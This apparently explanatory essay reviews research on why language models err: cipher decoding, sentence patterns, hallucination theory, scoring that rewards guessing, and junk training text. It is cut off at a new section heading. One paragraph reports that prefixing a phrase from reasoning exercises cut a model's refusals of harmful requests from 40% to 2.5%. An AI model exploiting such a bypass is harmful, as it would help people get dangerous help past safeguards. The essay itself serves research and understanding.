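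Writing out the steps doesn't solve the problem. A model produces each step by predicting text too, so a likely word can displace the right one at any point. McCoy and colleagues suggest another possible explanation, that a reasoning model may choose between several lines of reasoning and favour the one with the more plausible answer. They couldn't check either explanation because OpenAI hides o1's reasoning. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) examined visible reasoning in other models. It sorted words into five bands of probability, encoded them with all 25 shifts and asked models to decode them step by step. Working in steps helped considerably, but the models remained far from perfect.

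*Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) gives an example of such an error. GPT-4o had to decode "udnler coptzh" with a shift of 3. It correctly described the method and decoded the second word as "zlmqwe", which means nothing. For the first word it wrote "ranker", but moving each letter back three places gives "rakibo". This is only one answer, and GPT-4o isn't a reasoning model, but this is the kind of mistake the theory predicts.

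*CipherBank* (2025) found that all the models it tested made many errors on names in two relatively complicated ciphers. Names are hard to guess from context, so this result also fits the idea that models make more errors when the correct answer is unlikely. It is weaker evidence, though, because names can be hard for other reasons, such as unusual spelling.

The o1 figures are two years old, so the 47% score may not reflect how current models perform. Users can also avoid the problem if the system hands the task to a component that runs ordinary code, an option McCoy and colleagues point out, since a few lines of Python will decode "owl" as reliably as "own".

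### Answering the sentence pattern instead of the question

The form of a question can also mislead a model. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) studied sentence patterns, meaning sequences of parts of speech such as adverb, verb, name, verb. "Where is Paris located?" has that pattern, and so does the nonsensical "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" In their best-known example, a model answered "France" to both.

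In their main experiment, they fine-tuned three sizes of OLMo-2, an open model, on 21,606 facts about places, people, organisations and creative works. Each type of fact always appeared in its own sentence pattern. The largest model completed 94% of the facts correctly in the familiar pattern, and 93% when antonyms replaced key words and distorted the meaning. Its score fell to 40% when the researchers put the facts into another topic's pattern.

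The Paris example makes the effect look stronger than it was. The three models in this experiment gave the expected answer to only 13% to 24% of the prompts made of random words in the familiar pattern, although an MIT News article by Adam Zewe reports that models often gave the correct answer even when the question was complete nonsense. The training sentences were also deliberately vague, along the lines of "X has an association with Y", so the pattern was one of the few clues to which fact the researchers wanted. The experiment shows that a model can learn to rely on sentence patterns, but it doesn't measure how much models rely on them after training on ordinary text, which is more varied.

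Shaib and colleagues also tested models as their developers had released them. When they replaced words with synonyms in a tweet-sentiment task, GPT-4o scored 69% with familiar patterns and 36% with unfamiliar ones. But they couldn't see GPT-4o's training data, so they counted a pattern as familiar if the model had already answered correctly with it. This method creates part of the gap, because a model whose answers varied for any reason would probably do better on patterns it had already got right. The researchers call the GPT-4o results speculative, and they didn't test reasoning models.

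Their result on harmful requests is harder to dismiss. OLMo-2-7B refused 40% of 1,000 such requests, but only 2.5% when the team put a phrase from a set of reasoning exercises before each request. A phrase from a set of mathematics exercises raised refusals to 48%, so the drop wasn't simply due to adding irrelevant text.

### One puzzle with different numbers

Changing only the numbers in a problem can also make a model fail. In *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) used a puzzle in which Alice has N brothers and M sisters, and the model must work out how many sisters her brother has. The answer is M + 1, because Alice is his sister too. They gave GPT-4 four versions that differed only in the numbers, none of them above 7, and ran each one 60 times. GPT-4 was almost always wrong on one version and almost always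 right on another, a difference that an average over the four would have hidden.

They then tested whether the models lacked some basic skill by keeping the puzzle's opening but asking simpler questions: how many brothers Alice's sister has, how many siblings Alice has, or how many girls there are in total. They chose the numbers so that the correct answers matched those of the four original versions. The models answered these questions correctly whatever the numbers were. The models could therefore read the problem, add, and count Alice as a girl, but they didn't reliably combine these steps to answer the original question. Reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, did clearly better on average, but their scores still varied widely between equivalent versions.

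This design exposes unreliability well but doesn't explain why models do better with some numbers than others. As with GPT-4's counting errors, the right answers to some versions might be more common in text, but the researchers didn't measure that. The puzzle may also have been in some models' training data. When the researchers fine-tuned a small Llama model on examples of the puzzle, the model's accuracy rose from zero to a high level across the versions. A good score on a puzzle that has been online for a while is therefore weak evidence that a model can solve new ones like it.

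### Following the rules of an invented language

If models could only repeat familiar patterns, they should fail when an instruction requires text unlike anything in their training data. Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues tested this in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, a September 2026 preprint, by describing the rules of invented languages in plain English without giving any examples of the languages. They collected 50 answers per rule from GPT-4o, OLMo, Llama and Qwen, and ran Qwen both with and without its reasoning mode.

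In one experiment, the team gave models a list of letter pairs that are rare in English. Some prompts described the pairs as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in it. Others included the same list but asked for an ordinary English story. In GPT-4o's typical answer, the rare pairs made up 57% of all letter pairs in the first case and 0.2% in the second. GPT-4o was therefore responding to what the prompt asked for, not just copying the list. Llama, the only model without instruction training, showed no reliable difference between the two kinds of prompt.

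Another rule required models to add an irrelevant second verb after each verb. When the instructions stressed that the two verbs should have unrelated meanings, every model chose less closely related pairs, even though verbs that appear together in English are usually related. The hardest tasks required translations that followed about 15 or more rules at once, and Qwen in reasoning mode sometimes matched the answer key exactly. The researchers also searched eight large training collections for phrases from their prompts and answers, and found no sign that the models had seen the tasks before.

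These results are good evidence against the claim that models only reproduce superficial word patterns. They are consistent with McCoy and colleagues' prediction that unlikely outputs would be harder but not impossible. In the earlier formula, a clear instruction can be strong enough evidence to outweigh the general improbability of the answer. Zimmerman and colleagues also found signs of the same bias towards familiar text. Their hardest translation task replaced letters with numbers and punctuation marks. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, GPT-4o's typical score on this task was 0.06, compared with 0.65 for Qwen in reasoning mode. The task also had slightly more rules than the alphabetic one, so unfamiliar symbols may not account for the whole drop in scores between the two.

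In the experiment, a model counts as following a rule if its answers move clearly in the right direction, which is enough to show that the ability exists. A cipher requires more precision, because one wrong letter can change "owl" into a different word.

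## Birthdays: errors that come from error-free text

A model that applied the cipher exactly would always decode "owl" correctly, but no procedure can derive a stranger's birthday. In May 2025, researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for the birthday of the computer scientist Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong, since his birthday is in autumn.

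Plausible falsehoods like these are called hallucinations. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, pretraining produces them even if every sentence in the training text is true. Three of the paper's four authors worked at OpenAI. *Nature* published a revised version in April 2026.

### Writing text and judging it

The proof links writing text to judging whether a finished text is valid. If a model's probabilities don't separate valid texts from false ones, the model will write false ones.

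Every plausible text, which excludes gibberish, belongs either to V, the set of valid texts, or to E, the set of errors. |V| and |E| are the numbers of texts in each set. The training text contains only members of V, some more often than others. After pretraining, the model assigns a probability to every text. The total probability it assigns to E, called err, is how often it generates something false.

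The judging task is called "Is it valid?". Half of its examples are valid texts, as frequent as they are in the training text, and the other half are errors picked uniformly at random. To use the model as a judge, one looks up the probability it gives to each example and calls the example valid if that probability is above 1/|E|. The share of examples that this method gets wrong is err_iiv. The theorem is

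err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The term |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, measures one kind of miscalibration. For all the texts to which the model gives a probability above 1/|E|, δ is the difference between their total probability according to the model and their total share of the source that the training text comes from.

For a single birthday, one date is right and 364 are wrong, so |V| is 1 and |E| is 364. Suppose the training text never mentions this birthday and the model gives every date a probability of 1/365. That is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the judge rejects every date, including the right one. The right date makes up half of the test, so err_iiv is 1/2. No date is above the threshold, so δ is 0. The theorem gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which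 is also 99.7%.

### Why the bound holds

The proof treats texts above and below the threshold separately. The model assigns each false text above the threshold a probability greater than 1/|E|, but that text makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the judging test. Each such mistake therefore adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv.

Below the threshold, the judge's mistakes are valid texts to which the model assigns too little probability. Suppose such texts make up 20% of what the source produces. They make up 10% of the judging test, because only half of the test is valid text. If the model is calibrated, it also puts 20% of its probability below the threshold. There are at most |V| valid texts there, each with a probability of no more than 1/|E|, so they take up only a little of that 20% and nearly all of it goes to errors.

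The argument depends on calibration, which is a weaker requirement than accuracy. A weather forecaster whose average forecast matches how often it rains is calibrated in a minimal sense, even if the forecasts for individual days are poor. Kalai and colleagues explain why pretraining should make δ small. If the texts above the threshold had 70% of the model's probability but only 60% of the source's, scaling all their probabilities down slightly would reduce the loss, so training that works well wouldn't stop there.

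A model that always says "I don't know" makes no errors, which is consistent with the theorem. Suppose the source in the birthday example always gives the date. The model puts all its probability on "I don't know", which never appears in the source, so δ is 1. The lower bound on the error rate then falls below zero, so it doesn't rule out a model with no errors. Such a model predicts its training text very badly, so pretraining wouldn't produce it. A model that only repeated true documents from its training text would also avoid errors, but it would assign no probability to true statements it hadn't seen.

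### Facts that appear only once

For birthdays, the theorem leads to an estimate based on how often each fact appears. Suppose the training text contains 1,000 statements of birthdays, and 200 of them are the only mention of that person's birthday. The singleton rate is then 200/1,000, or 20%, and a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong.

The errors concern people who don't appear in the training text at all. They need not concern the 200 people who appear once, since the model may have memorised their birthdays. The singleton rate estimates how often a question will be about a person who doesn't appear, using a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of a birdwatcher's sightings were of species seen only once, the chance that the next sighting will be of a new species is also about a fifth. In the proof, the missing birthdays could be picked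 at random after training without changing the result, so any guess has only a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

The singleton rate is a fraction of statements, not of people. If 200 people appeared once and another 800 appeared five times each, there would be 4,200 statements, and the rate would be 200 out of 4,200, or about 4.8%.

The full result also has correction terms. With N training statements and a singleton rate of sr, the bound for birthdays is

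err ≥ sr − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

and it holds with a probability of at least 99%. With only 1,000 statements, the third term is about 2.4, so the theorem guarantees nothing and the 20% is just an estimate. With 100 million statements and the same singleton rate, that term is about 0.015, and a calibrated model must get at least 18% of the questions wrong. The researchers also describe a calibrated model that would get only about 20% wrong, so nobody could prove a much higher minimum.

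This version assumes that each question has one right answer, that the answers are random and unrelated, and that there is only one way to write each. It also assumes that the training text consists of questions and answers, with the same mix of questions that users will ask. Kalai and colleagues call this last assumption unrealistic and expect more errors where it fails, but don't prove that.

*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) describes simulations in which Miao and Kearns varied how much of the training set was novel, and the hallucination rate changed as an earlier version of the theory had predicted. The simulations give the mechanism some support but don't show how many of a commercial model's errors come from it.

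### Would giving up calibration help?

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, argue that training a model that isn't calibrated isn't enough to avoid errors, even though the theorem depends on calibration. They work with the earlier version of the theorem, which Kalai and Vempala published in 2024, and replace calibration with a simpler property called the innovation rate. This is the probability a model gives to statements that aren't in its training text.

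This framework assumes that everything in the training text is true, so a model can hallucinate only if it innovates. Das and Srivastava show that, with high probability, a model that innovates will also hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated. Under the basic assumptions of the 2024 result, the guarantee weakened as the training text grew, which left open the possibility that enough text would end hallucination. Das and Srivastava's bounds don't weaken in this way, so more text alone can't eliminate hallucination in a model that still innovates.

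The result relies on the assumption that all statements missing from the training text are equally likely to be true. This is reasonable for birthdays but not for arithmetic, since a calculator gives correct answers to sums that no one has written down. Kalai and colleagues show that errors aren't inevitable by describing a system that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise says "I don't know". By Das and Srivastava's definition, this system innovates whenever it does a new sum, but it makes no errors because the new statements follow a rule.

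### Spelling, birthdays and exceptions

How reliably a model gets a fact right depends heavily on whether the fact follows a pattern. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, compares the problem to labelling photos of pets. A program can learn to tell cats from dogs from millions of photos, but no program can learn to tell a pet's birthday from its photo. Spelling is like telling cats from dogs, because the same patterns recur throughout the training text. Large models therefore rarely misspell words, including many they have seldom seen.

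Some errors occur even though a pattern exists. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials, but the right answer is 1. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spelled the word out and counted correctly. They attribute such failures to a model that is poorly suited to the task, partly because it processes tokens instead of letters. They suggest that invented book and article references may have a similar cause, since most publications are mentioned in several places and so have a low singleton rate.

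The contrast also suggests that a model can work out exceptions to rules when they follow a pattern but must learn others individually. This is an inference from the theorem, which the paper doesn't apply to exceptions. Many shops refund faulty goods even when they refuse other returns, so a model that has learned from enough returns policies could work out that a faulty final-sale jacket probably qualifies for a refund. But no pattern would reveal that one particular shop refuses to take back swimwear, or accepts shoes for 45 days instead of 30. The model has to learn such an exception as it would a birthday, and can't work it out if the only page that states it is missing from the training text.

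The formal bound guarantees nothing for yes-or-no exceptions, because with only one wrong answer, the correction rises from 2/364, its value for birthdays, to 2. In practice, an unseen exception may be worse than an unseen birthday. No date stands out as the likely birthday, so the model's probabilities show that it is unsure. With an exception, the ordinary rule favours the wrong answer, so a model that has learned the rule well would output "refund" with high confidence.

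This explanation applies when a user asks about a rule without supplying its text. It doesn't explain the errors on the spacecraft rules, because those models had every exception in the prompt.

### When the training text is wrong

Large collections of real training text contain many factual errors, and pretrained models may repeat them. Kalai and colleagues discuss this problem only briefly, under the phrase "garbage in, garbage out". They don't model it mathematically, but they expect error rates to be higher than their bound when the text is imperfect. They add that post-training reduces some of these errors, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

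Perfect text would therefore remove one source of error but leave another. If every page gave the new height of Mount Bartle Frere, no model would learn the old one, but a model would still have no way to know a birthday that no page mentions. The theorem also doesn't account for any effect junk text may have on how well a model stores the true facts around it.

Adding admissions of ignorance to the training text wouldn't solve the problem either. The theorem already covers training text that contains "I don't know". A calibrated model outputs that phrase about as often as it appears in the text, and otherwise guesses.

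### Why guessing scores better than "I don't know"

The theorem applies to pretrained models, and post-training can change them. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a short talk on the work, Vempala says post-training could in principle reduce hallucinations to zero. The researchers say this hasn't happened because most tests give a model one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know".

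Suppose a test has 100 questions. A model knows the answers to 60 and has a 25% chance of guessing each of the others.

| | Right | Wrong | No answer | One point per right answer | Same, minus one per wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses when unsure | 70 | 30 | 0 | 70 | 40 |
| Says "I don't know" when unsure | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 60 |

Under the usual scoring, the model that guesses does better despite its 30 errors. This is true however unlikely the guesses are to be right, because even a 1 in 365 chance of a point is better than none. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give it some credit, but possibly less than it would give an answer with factual errors.

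The revised paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), compares two small OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 20.6% of the questions correctly and 76.8% incorrectly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and only 20.8% incorrectly, because it declined to answer the other 63.2%. A ranking by accuracy would put o4-mini first. When both models were told to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini scored 21.8% and o4-mini 20.2%, so GPT-5-mini's lower score on the first test came from declining to answer rather than from a lack of knowledge.

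This is good evidence that accuracy scores favour guessing, but weaker evidence that they cause models to guess. The researchers argue that developers choose data and methods partly based on these scores. That is plausible, but they didn't train models under different scoring systems to measure the effect. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it scored lower than its predecessor on this test, so developers don't always follow the incentive.

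### Stating the cost of a mistake

The proposed remedy is to penalise wrong answers and tell the model the penalty in advance. The prompt sets a confidence threshold t, such as 75%, and asks the model to answer only if it is more confident than that. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is q, its expected score for answering is

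q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t) = (q − t)/(1 − t)

The expected gain from answering is positive only when q, the model's chance of being right, is greater than the threshold t. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points. A model with an 80% chance of being right should answer, for an expected gain of 0.2 points. At 60%, it should decline, because it would lose 0.6 points on average by answering. With a threshold of 0, wrong answers lose no points and the scoring is the same as today's.

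Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea. Several national exams, including the American SAT, use or have used them. Kalai and colleagues depart from most earlier work on language models by proposing to state the threshold in the prompt and to add it to the main tests that developers already report. Stating the threshold lets a single model do well under all the penalties by adjusting when it answers, whereas with a hidden threshold a cautious model does best under some penalties and one that guesses more does best under others.

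### How often models decline to answer

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues ran four larger models on SimpleQA. They published each model's accuracy and a second score that subtracts one point for every wrong answer. The difference between the two gives the share of wrong answers. The first three columns below come from that calculation and are accurate to within a point or two.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score, penalty not stated | Score, penalty stated |
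|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 0.07 | 0.14 |

Three of the four models almost always answered, and GPT-5 and Grok 4 were wrong nearly as often as they were right. Opus 4.5 declined to answer a third of the questions. Stating the penalty improved every model's score. These figures don't rank the models fairly, because the researchers used default settings and didn't equalise costs. Newer models may also behave differently.

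The researchers also tried a simple way to reduce errors. The model answered each question twice, checked whether the answers agreed, and declined to answer if they didn't. With no scoring rule in the prompt, this cut errors but also lowered accuracy for all four models. Gemini's accuracy, for instance, fell from 71% to 61%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the method. With the scoring rule in the prompt, the method improved every model's score at every penalty they tried.

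However, the models adjusted too little when the penalty for mistakes rose. All four declined more often as the threshold rose, but without the double check they all scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9 points, which is worse than if they had declined every question. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports a similar failure on harder tests. Average scores fell well below zero as the penalty grew, and also telling models to use their own confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

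The models seem to have some usable sense of their own uncertainty. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) measured the confidence of GPT-4o, an older model, from the probabilities it gave to its answers. GPT-4o declined more often as its confidence fell, and was as likely to decline as to answer when its confidence was about 77%, although the prompt set no threshold. Getting a model to move its threshold when the stakes change seems harder. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes an earlier, failed attempt to train one model to follow any threshold given in the prompt. The researchers behind that attempt said the wide range of thresholds used in training made it hard for the model to learn a consistent strategy.

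Users also rarely state a threshold, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. A model that does well when the prompt gives the penalty may still have to infer that a wrong lift capacity matters more than a wrong acronym. And a threshold only prevents errors when the model's confidence falls below it. If a model is 95% confident that a shop will refund a swimsuit because most shops would, it will answer at a threshold of 90% and be wrong about the one shop that won't.

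## Invented biographies mixed with junk text

Much of the text on the web is true but hardly worth learning, such as the serial number of one particular product. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured how such text affects the learning of useful facts around it by training small models on biographies of invented people. The claim that junk text slows this learning comes from their experiment.

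### Counting what a model knows

Each invented person has a birth date, a birth city, a university, a major, an employer and a city of work. A program picks these values at random, except for the city of work, which the employer determines. It then turns them into sentences such as "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996." The program has 50 wordings for each kind of sentence and shuffles the order of the sentences, so two biographies of the same person almost never match. A model can't work out these facts from anything else it has learned, and the researchers know exactly how much there is to learn.

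An exposure is one appearance of a fact during training, in any wording. A single pass over a large web collection may include a million exposures to a well-known fact.

Allen-Zhu and Li count knowledge in bits. The program draws birth dates from 12 months, 28 days and 200 years, which gives 67,200 possibilities. If a model gives the right date a probability of p, it has learned

log₂(67,200 × p) bits

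about that date. A model that is certain of the right date has learned 16 bits, one that gives it a probability of a half has learned 15, and one that spreads its probability evenly has learned nothing. All the facts about one person come to 47.6 bits, and in a set of 100,000 people the name adds about 11. The filler words around the facts don't count.

The capacity ratio is the number of bits a model stores divided by its number of parameters, or weights. A model with 100 million parameters that stores 220 million bits has a ratio of 2.2. For models with 1 million to 500 million parameters trained without junk text, the ratio peaked at about 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures and about 1 after 100. The models had learned more than word sequences, because after fine-tuning on questions about half of the people, they could answer questions about most of what they had stored on the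 other half.

### Seven parts junk to one part useful

The researchers then built a mixture. One eighth of the tokens came from biographies of the useful people, whose facts they would test. The other seven eighths came from biographies of people drawn from a separate pool of 100 million. "Junk" here doesn't mean false or badly written, since both kinds of biography came from the same program. The difference is how often each person comes back. With 200,000 useful people and 100 exposures each, the proportions imply that a junk person appeared 1.4 times on average. (Allen-Zhu and Li give 0.2, which seems to leave out the factor of seven.)

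The useful facts appeared as many times as in the run without junk, so training took eight times as long.

| Junk in the other seven eighths | Exposures of each useful fact | Capacity for useful facts, compared with 100 exposures and no junk |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million people | 100 | Up to 20 times lower |
| 100 million people | 300 | 3 times lower |
| 100 million people | 600 | 1.5 times lower |
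| 100 million people | 1,000 | 1.3 times lower |
| 1,000 people, repeated constantly | 100 | Unchanged |

The comparison in the last column makes the later rows look better than they are. With 1,000 exposures, a model trained without junk would store about 2 bits per parameter, while the model trained with junk stored roughly 0.8, so at equal exposures junk reduces storage by a factor of about 2.6. The model trained with junk also stored less than the one it is compared with in the last column, despite having read 80 times as much text.

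Poor training settings probably don't explain the harm from junk text. Allen-Zhu and Li tried more learning rates (which set the size of each adjustment to the weights) for the runs where junk did harm than for those where it didn't, which should have narrowed the gap between them.

### Why one-off facts get in the way

The repeated junk contains very little information. The biographies of a thousand people hold about 65,000 bits, which a model could store in about 32,000 parameters. Once it has stored them, its loss on those biographies is low, so they change the weights only slightly.

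The pool of 100 million people holds nearly 5 billion bits, several times what the largest of these models could store, so almost every junk biography contains facts the model can't predict. The loss is high, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights towards a birthday that will probably never come up again. Seven eighths of training consists of such adjustments, and they probably disturb what the model has begun to store about the useful people. The same kind of facts set the singleton rate, but here they also make the model worse at storing facts that appear often.

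This account suggests that one-off junk mainly slows learning rather than using up the model's capacity. When the useful biographies cover 200,000 people, each of those people appears about 70 times as often as each person in the junk, so storing the useful facts first would lower the training loss most. The loss of capacity shrinks as training continues, which fits this account, but nobody has shown that it would disappear.

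High-quality text can also keep a model from learning facts. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed similar biographies with real web pages that a filter had selected for educational value. When biographies made up 30% or less of the text, a model with 410 million parameters memorised almost none of them. At 40%, it got 80% of the facts right. More training barely helped below the threshold share. The accuracy of a model with 70 million parameters stayed near zero at a 20% share, even after training on each biography about 3,000 times.

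Gu and colleagues explain the jump by comparing the model to someone packing a knapsack. Suppose, with invented numbers, that using a little more capacity for patterns in web text would lower the average loss by 3 units, while using it for biographies would lower it by 2. The capacity should then go to web text. If the biographies become 60% more common, storing them lowers the loss by 3.2 units, so the capacity should go to them instead. Each biography lowers the loss by the same amount, so the model goes from storing almost none to storing most of them. A larger model has already captured the most valuable web patterns, so it starts storing biographies when they make up a smaller share of the training text.

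This may also explain why extra exposures helped in one experiment but hardly at all in the other. Real web text keeps providing patterns worth storing in the long run, while random one-off facts provide none.

Gu and colleagues found the same pattern with a skill. They replaced every page that mentioned "slope" in a collection of mathematical web pages with clean examples of how to calculate the slope of a line. Models again failed to learn the skill until they were large enough or the mathematical text made up a large enough share of their training data. A small model might therefore fail to learn a rarely stated exception even if every page that states it is correct and the rest of the text is good. In the biography experiments, one remedy was to discard some biographies at random. Each remaining person then appeared more often, and the models memorised more people in total.

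The 20-fold loss is not an estimate for commercial models. Allen-Zhu and Li's largest models had only about half a billion parameters, and the facts they learned were random by design, whereas many real facts fit a pattern or appear in several contexts. Model size seems especially important. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that larger models were surprisingly robust when researchers added random or shuffled words to ordinary web text, though that kind of junk differs from the junk biographies Allen-Zhu and Li used.

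### A marker on the useful documents

Allen-Zhu and Li then put a special token at the start of every useful biography and changed nothing else. At 100 exposures, the loss of capacity fell from 20-fold to 2-fold. At 300 exposures, the model stored as much as it had after 100 exposures without junk. Marking every junk document instead of the biographies also worked, but that would be harder on the web, where junk comes from many different sites.

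The marker has no meaning when training starts. The model can learn one because facts that follow the marker recur, so storing them lowers the loss later, while facts in unmarked text rarely recur. Without the marker, the only clue that a biography is useful is the person's name, which helps only after the model has learned 200,000 names. With the marker, the first token identifies the biography as useful, so the model can learn to store facts when the marker is present and to change little when it isn't. Allen-Zhu and Li expect web domain names to work the same way, so that a model would learn on its own that Wikipedia is rich in facts worth storing.

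*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2023) reports a related effect in fine-tuning, where tags indicating a source's reliability helped models prioritize the better information.

In the biography experiment, however, the model gives weight to a source because its facts recur, and every biography is true by definition. Domain names might help a model ignore a million serial numbers, but there is no reason to expect this mechanism to detect an outdated mountain height that many government pages repeat.

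### Quality tags and web addresses in realistic training

Labelling training text predates this experiment. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) had a second model score the training text for how well it matched human preferences. On three tasks, they compared five ways to use the scores. Conditional training, in which the model learns to predict text given its score, gave the best trade-off. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) explains that each sentence or line gets a "good" token if its score reaches a threshold and a "bad" token otherwise, and that the user prompts the model with the "good" token. The model still learns from bad text, but as an example of bad text. The aim was to avoid output such as toxic comments and personal information, so the results provide little evidence about factual knowledge.

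In the earlier mixture formula, a label replaces the model's estimate of what kind of source it is continuing. *Steerable by Design* (2026) points out that without a label, a few Reddit-like sentences could put a model trained on Wikipedia and Reddit into a "Reddit mode".

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, tested labels on real web text. They put the source site's domain name before each document for the first 90% of training and used plain documents for the last 10%. A model with 1.6 billion parameters averaged 56.7% on ten tests, compared with 55.7% for one trained normally on the same 160 billion tokens. Normal training needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%, so the method saved a third of the data. However, the gain was only one percentage point, and the researchers ran each experiment once.

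When Gao and colleagues replaced each domain name with a random string, the average was again 56.7%, so the labels didn't have to mean anything. Labels that gave only the last part of the name, such as "org", did worse, at 56.2%. The labels seem to help by showing which documents belong together. Gao and colleagues suggest that the model may learn to prioritise useful sources, as in the biography experiment, or may simply organise what it learns better, without identifying which sources are good. They couldn't tell which explanation is right.

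A label's meaning does matter when someone uses it to steer the model. On a test of common-sense questions, with no worked examples in the prompt, the model scored 54.7% without a label, 60.9% when the prompt began with the address of a trivia site, and 53.6% when it began with 4chan's, a forum known for offensive posts. The mixture formula would predict these results.

A gain of one point is small next to the tenfold improvement in the biography experiment. One likely reason is that the style of real text already indicates its source. An encyclopedia article doesn't read like a forum post, whereas the useful and junk biographies had the same style, and the marker was the only quick way to tell them apart. Gao and colleagues also used text that a quality filter had cleaned, and they tested general ability more than rare facts.

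### Which labels help, and when

Studies disagreed at first about quality labels. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) reported that web addresses sped up training but quality scores and topic labels made no noticeable difference. In *Beyond URLs*, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) attributed the quality scores' lack of effect to how coarse they were. The scores measured educational value, and the collection had already dropped everything below 3 out of 5, so rounding to whole numbers left only three groups. Those rounded scores didn't help, but scores with an extra digit let a model with 1.5 billion parameters match, after 60 billion tokens, the results of normal training on 100 billion. Giving the model both the score and the web address sped up early learning but brought no lasting benefit.

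Fan and colleagues also put the same five meaningless tokens before every document. The tokens carried no information about the source, but the model's average score still rose from 46.7% to 47.1%. Full web addresses raised it to 47.7%. The model had learned to attend to the five tokens differently in good and bad documents. It had apparently learned to distinguish documents by quality on its own and used the tokens to store that information.

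Coarse labels may still help if the user includes one in the prompt. In *Introspective X Training*, Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026) had a language model rate documents on five criteria, including factual accuracy, and put a label before the text, using five levels from "low" to "high". A model with 7.5 billion parameters, trained from scratch on the labelled text, averaged 48.7%, compared with 43.1% for an ordinary model trained without labels. The ordinary model could use the same labels in its prompts, so the wording of the prompt doesn't explain the gain. In a related run, the labelled model did only about as well as the ordinary one when the prompt contained no label. Fan and colleagues tested their models without real labels, which may be why their three quality levels didn't help, while the five levels here did.

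But in the from-scratch run, Cui and colleagues labelled only documents about mathematics and code, so any label marked a document as being about one of those topics. The largest gains were also in mathematics and code. The score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 35.8% to 50.2%, while the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, rose from 40.4% to 42.7%. Part of the improvement may therefore come from marking the topic rather than the quality.

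Developers have begun to use such labels when training large models. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a technical report on a released model, describes putting the content type, language, domain and source before each training example.

Labels can also do harm, because a model trained with them may not learn to work without them. When Gao and colleagues left out the final phase of training on unlabeled documents, their model's average score fell to 50.3%, well below that of normal training. In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) used artificial languages to study this problem. Five either-or choices determined the grammar of each training sequence. Half of the sequences had labels, which revealed none, some or all of these choices. The models then had to complete new sequences without labels.

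| Choices that the labels revealed in training | Correct after 5 tokens | Correct after 10 tokens | Correct after 25 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 83% | 82% |
| One | 80% | 82% | 88% |
| Three | 7% | 88% | 88% |
| All five | 0% | 74% | 83% |

Higuchi and colleagues explain this with a version of the mixture formula. Detailed labels make it easier to learn how each kind of text continues, but give the model less practice at recognising which kind it is reading. The labels therefore help when a prompt is long enough to make the kind of text obvious, but the model fails on short prompts, where it isn't obvious, even though half of its training sequences had no labels.

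These experiments used small models and artificial grammars, and five tokens of such a language aren't equivalent to five words of English. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about the gains on real text. Gao and colleagues' main tests put five worked examples in each prompt, which give a model many clues about the kind of text it should produce, while a customer who types "can I return this jacket?" gives it very few.

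## Popular tweets and random tokens as training text

The junk biographies made useful facts harder to learn, even though they were all true and well written. Two studies from late 2025 used text that most people would call bad, and their results seem to conflict. One reported that about 1.2 million tokens of popular tweets damaged the reasoning of language models that were already trained. The other reported that a model could learn to predict English even when half the answers it learned from were random tokens.

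### Four models trained further on tweets

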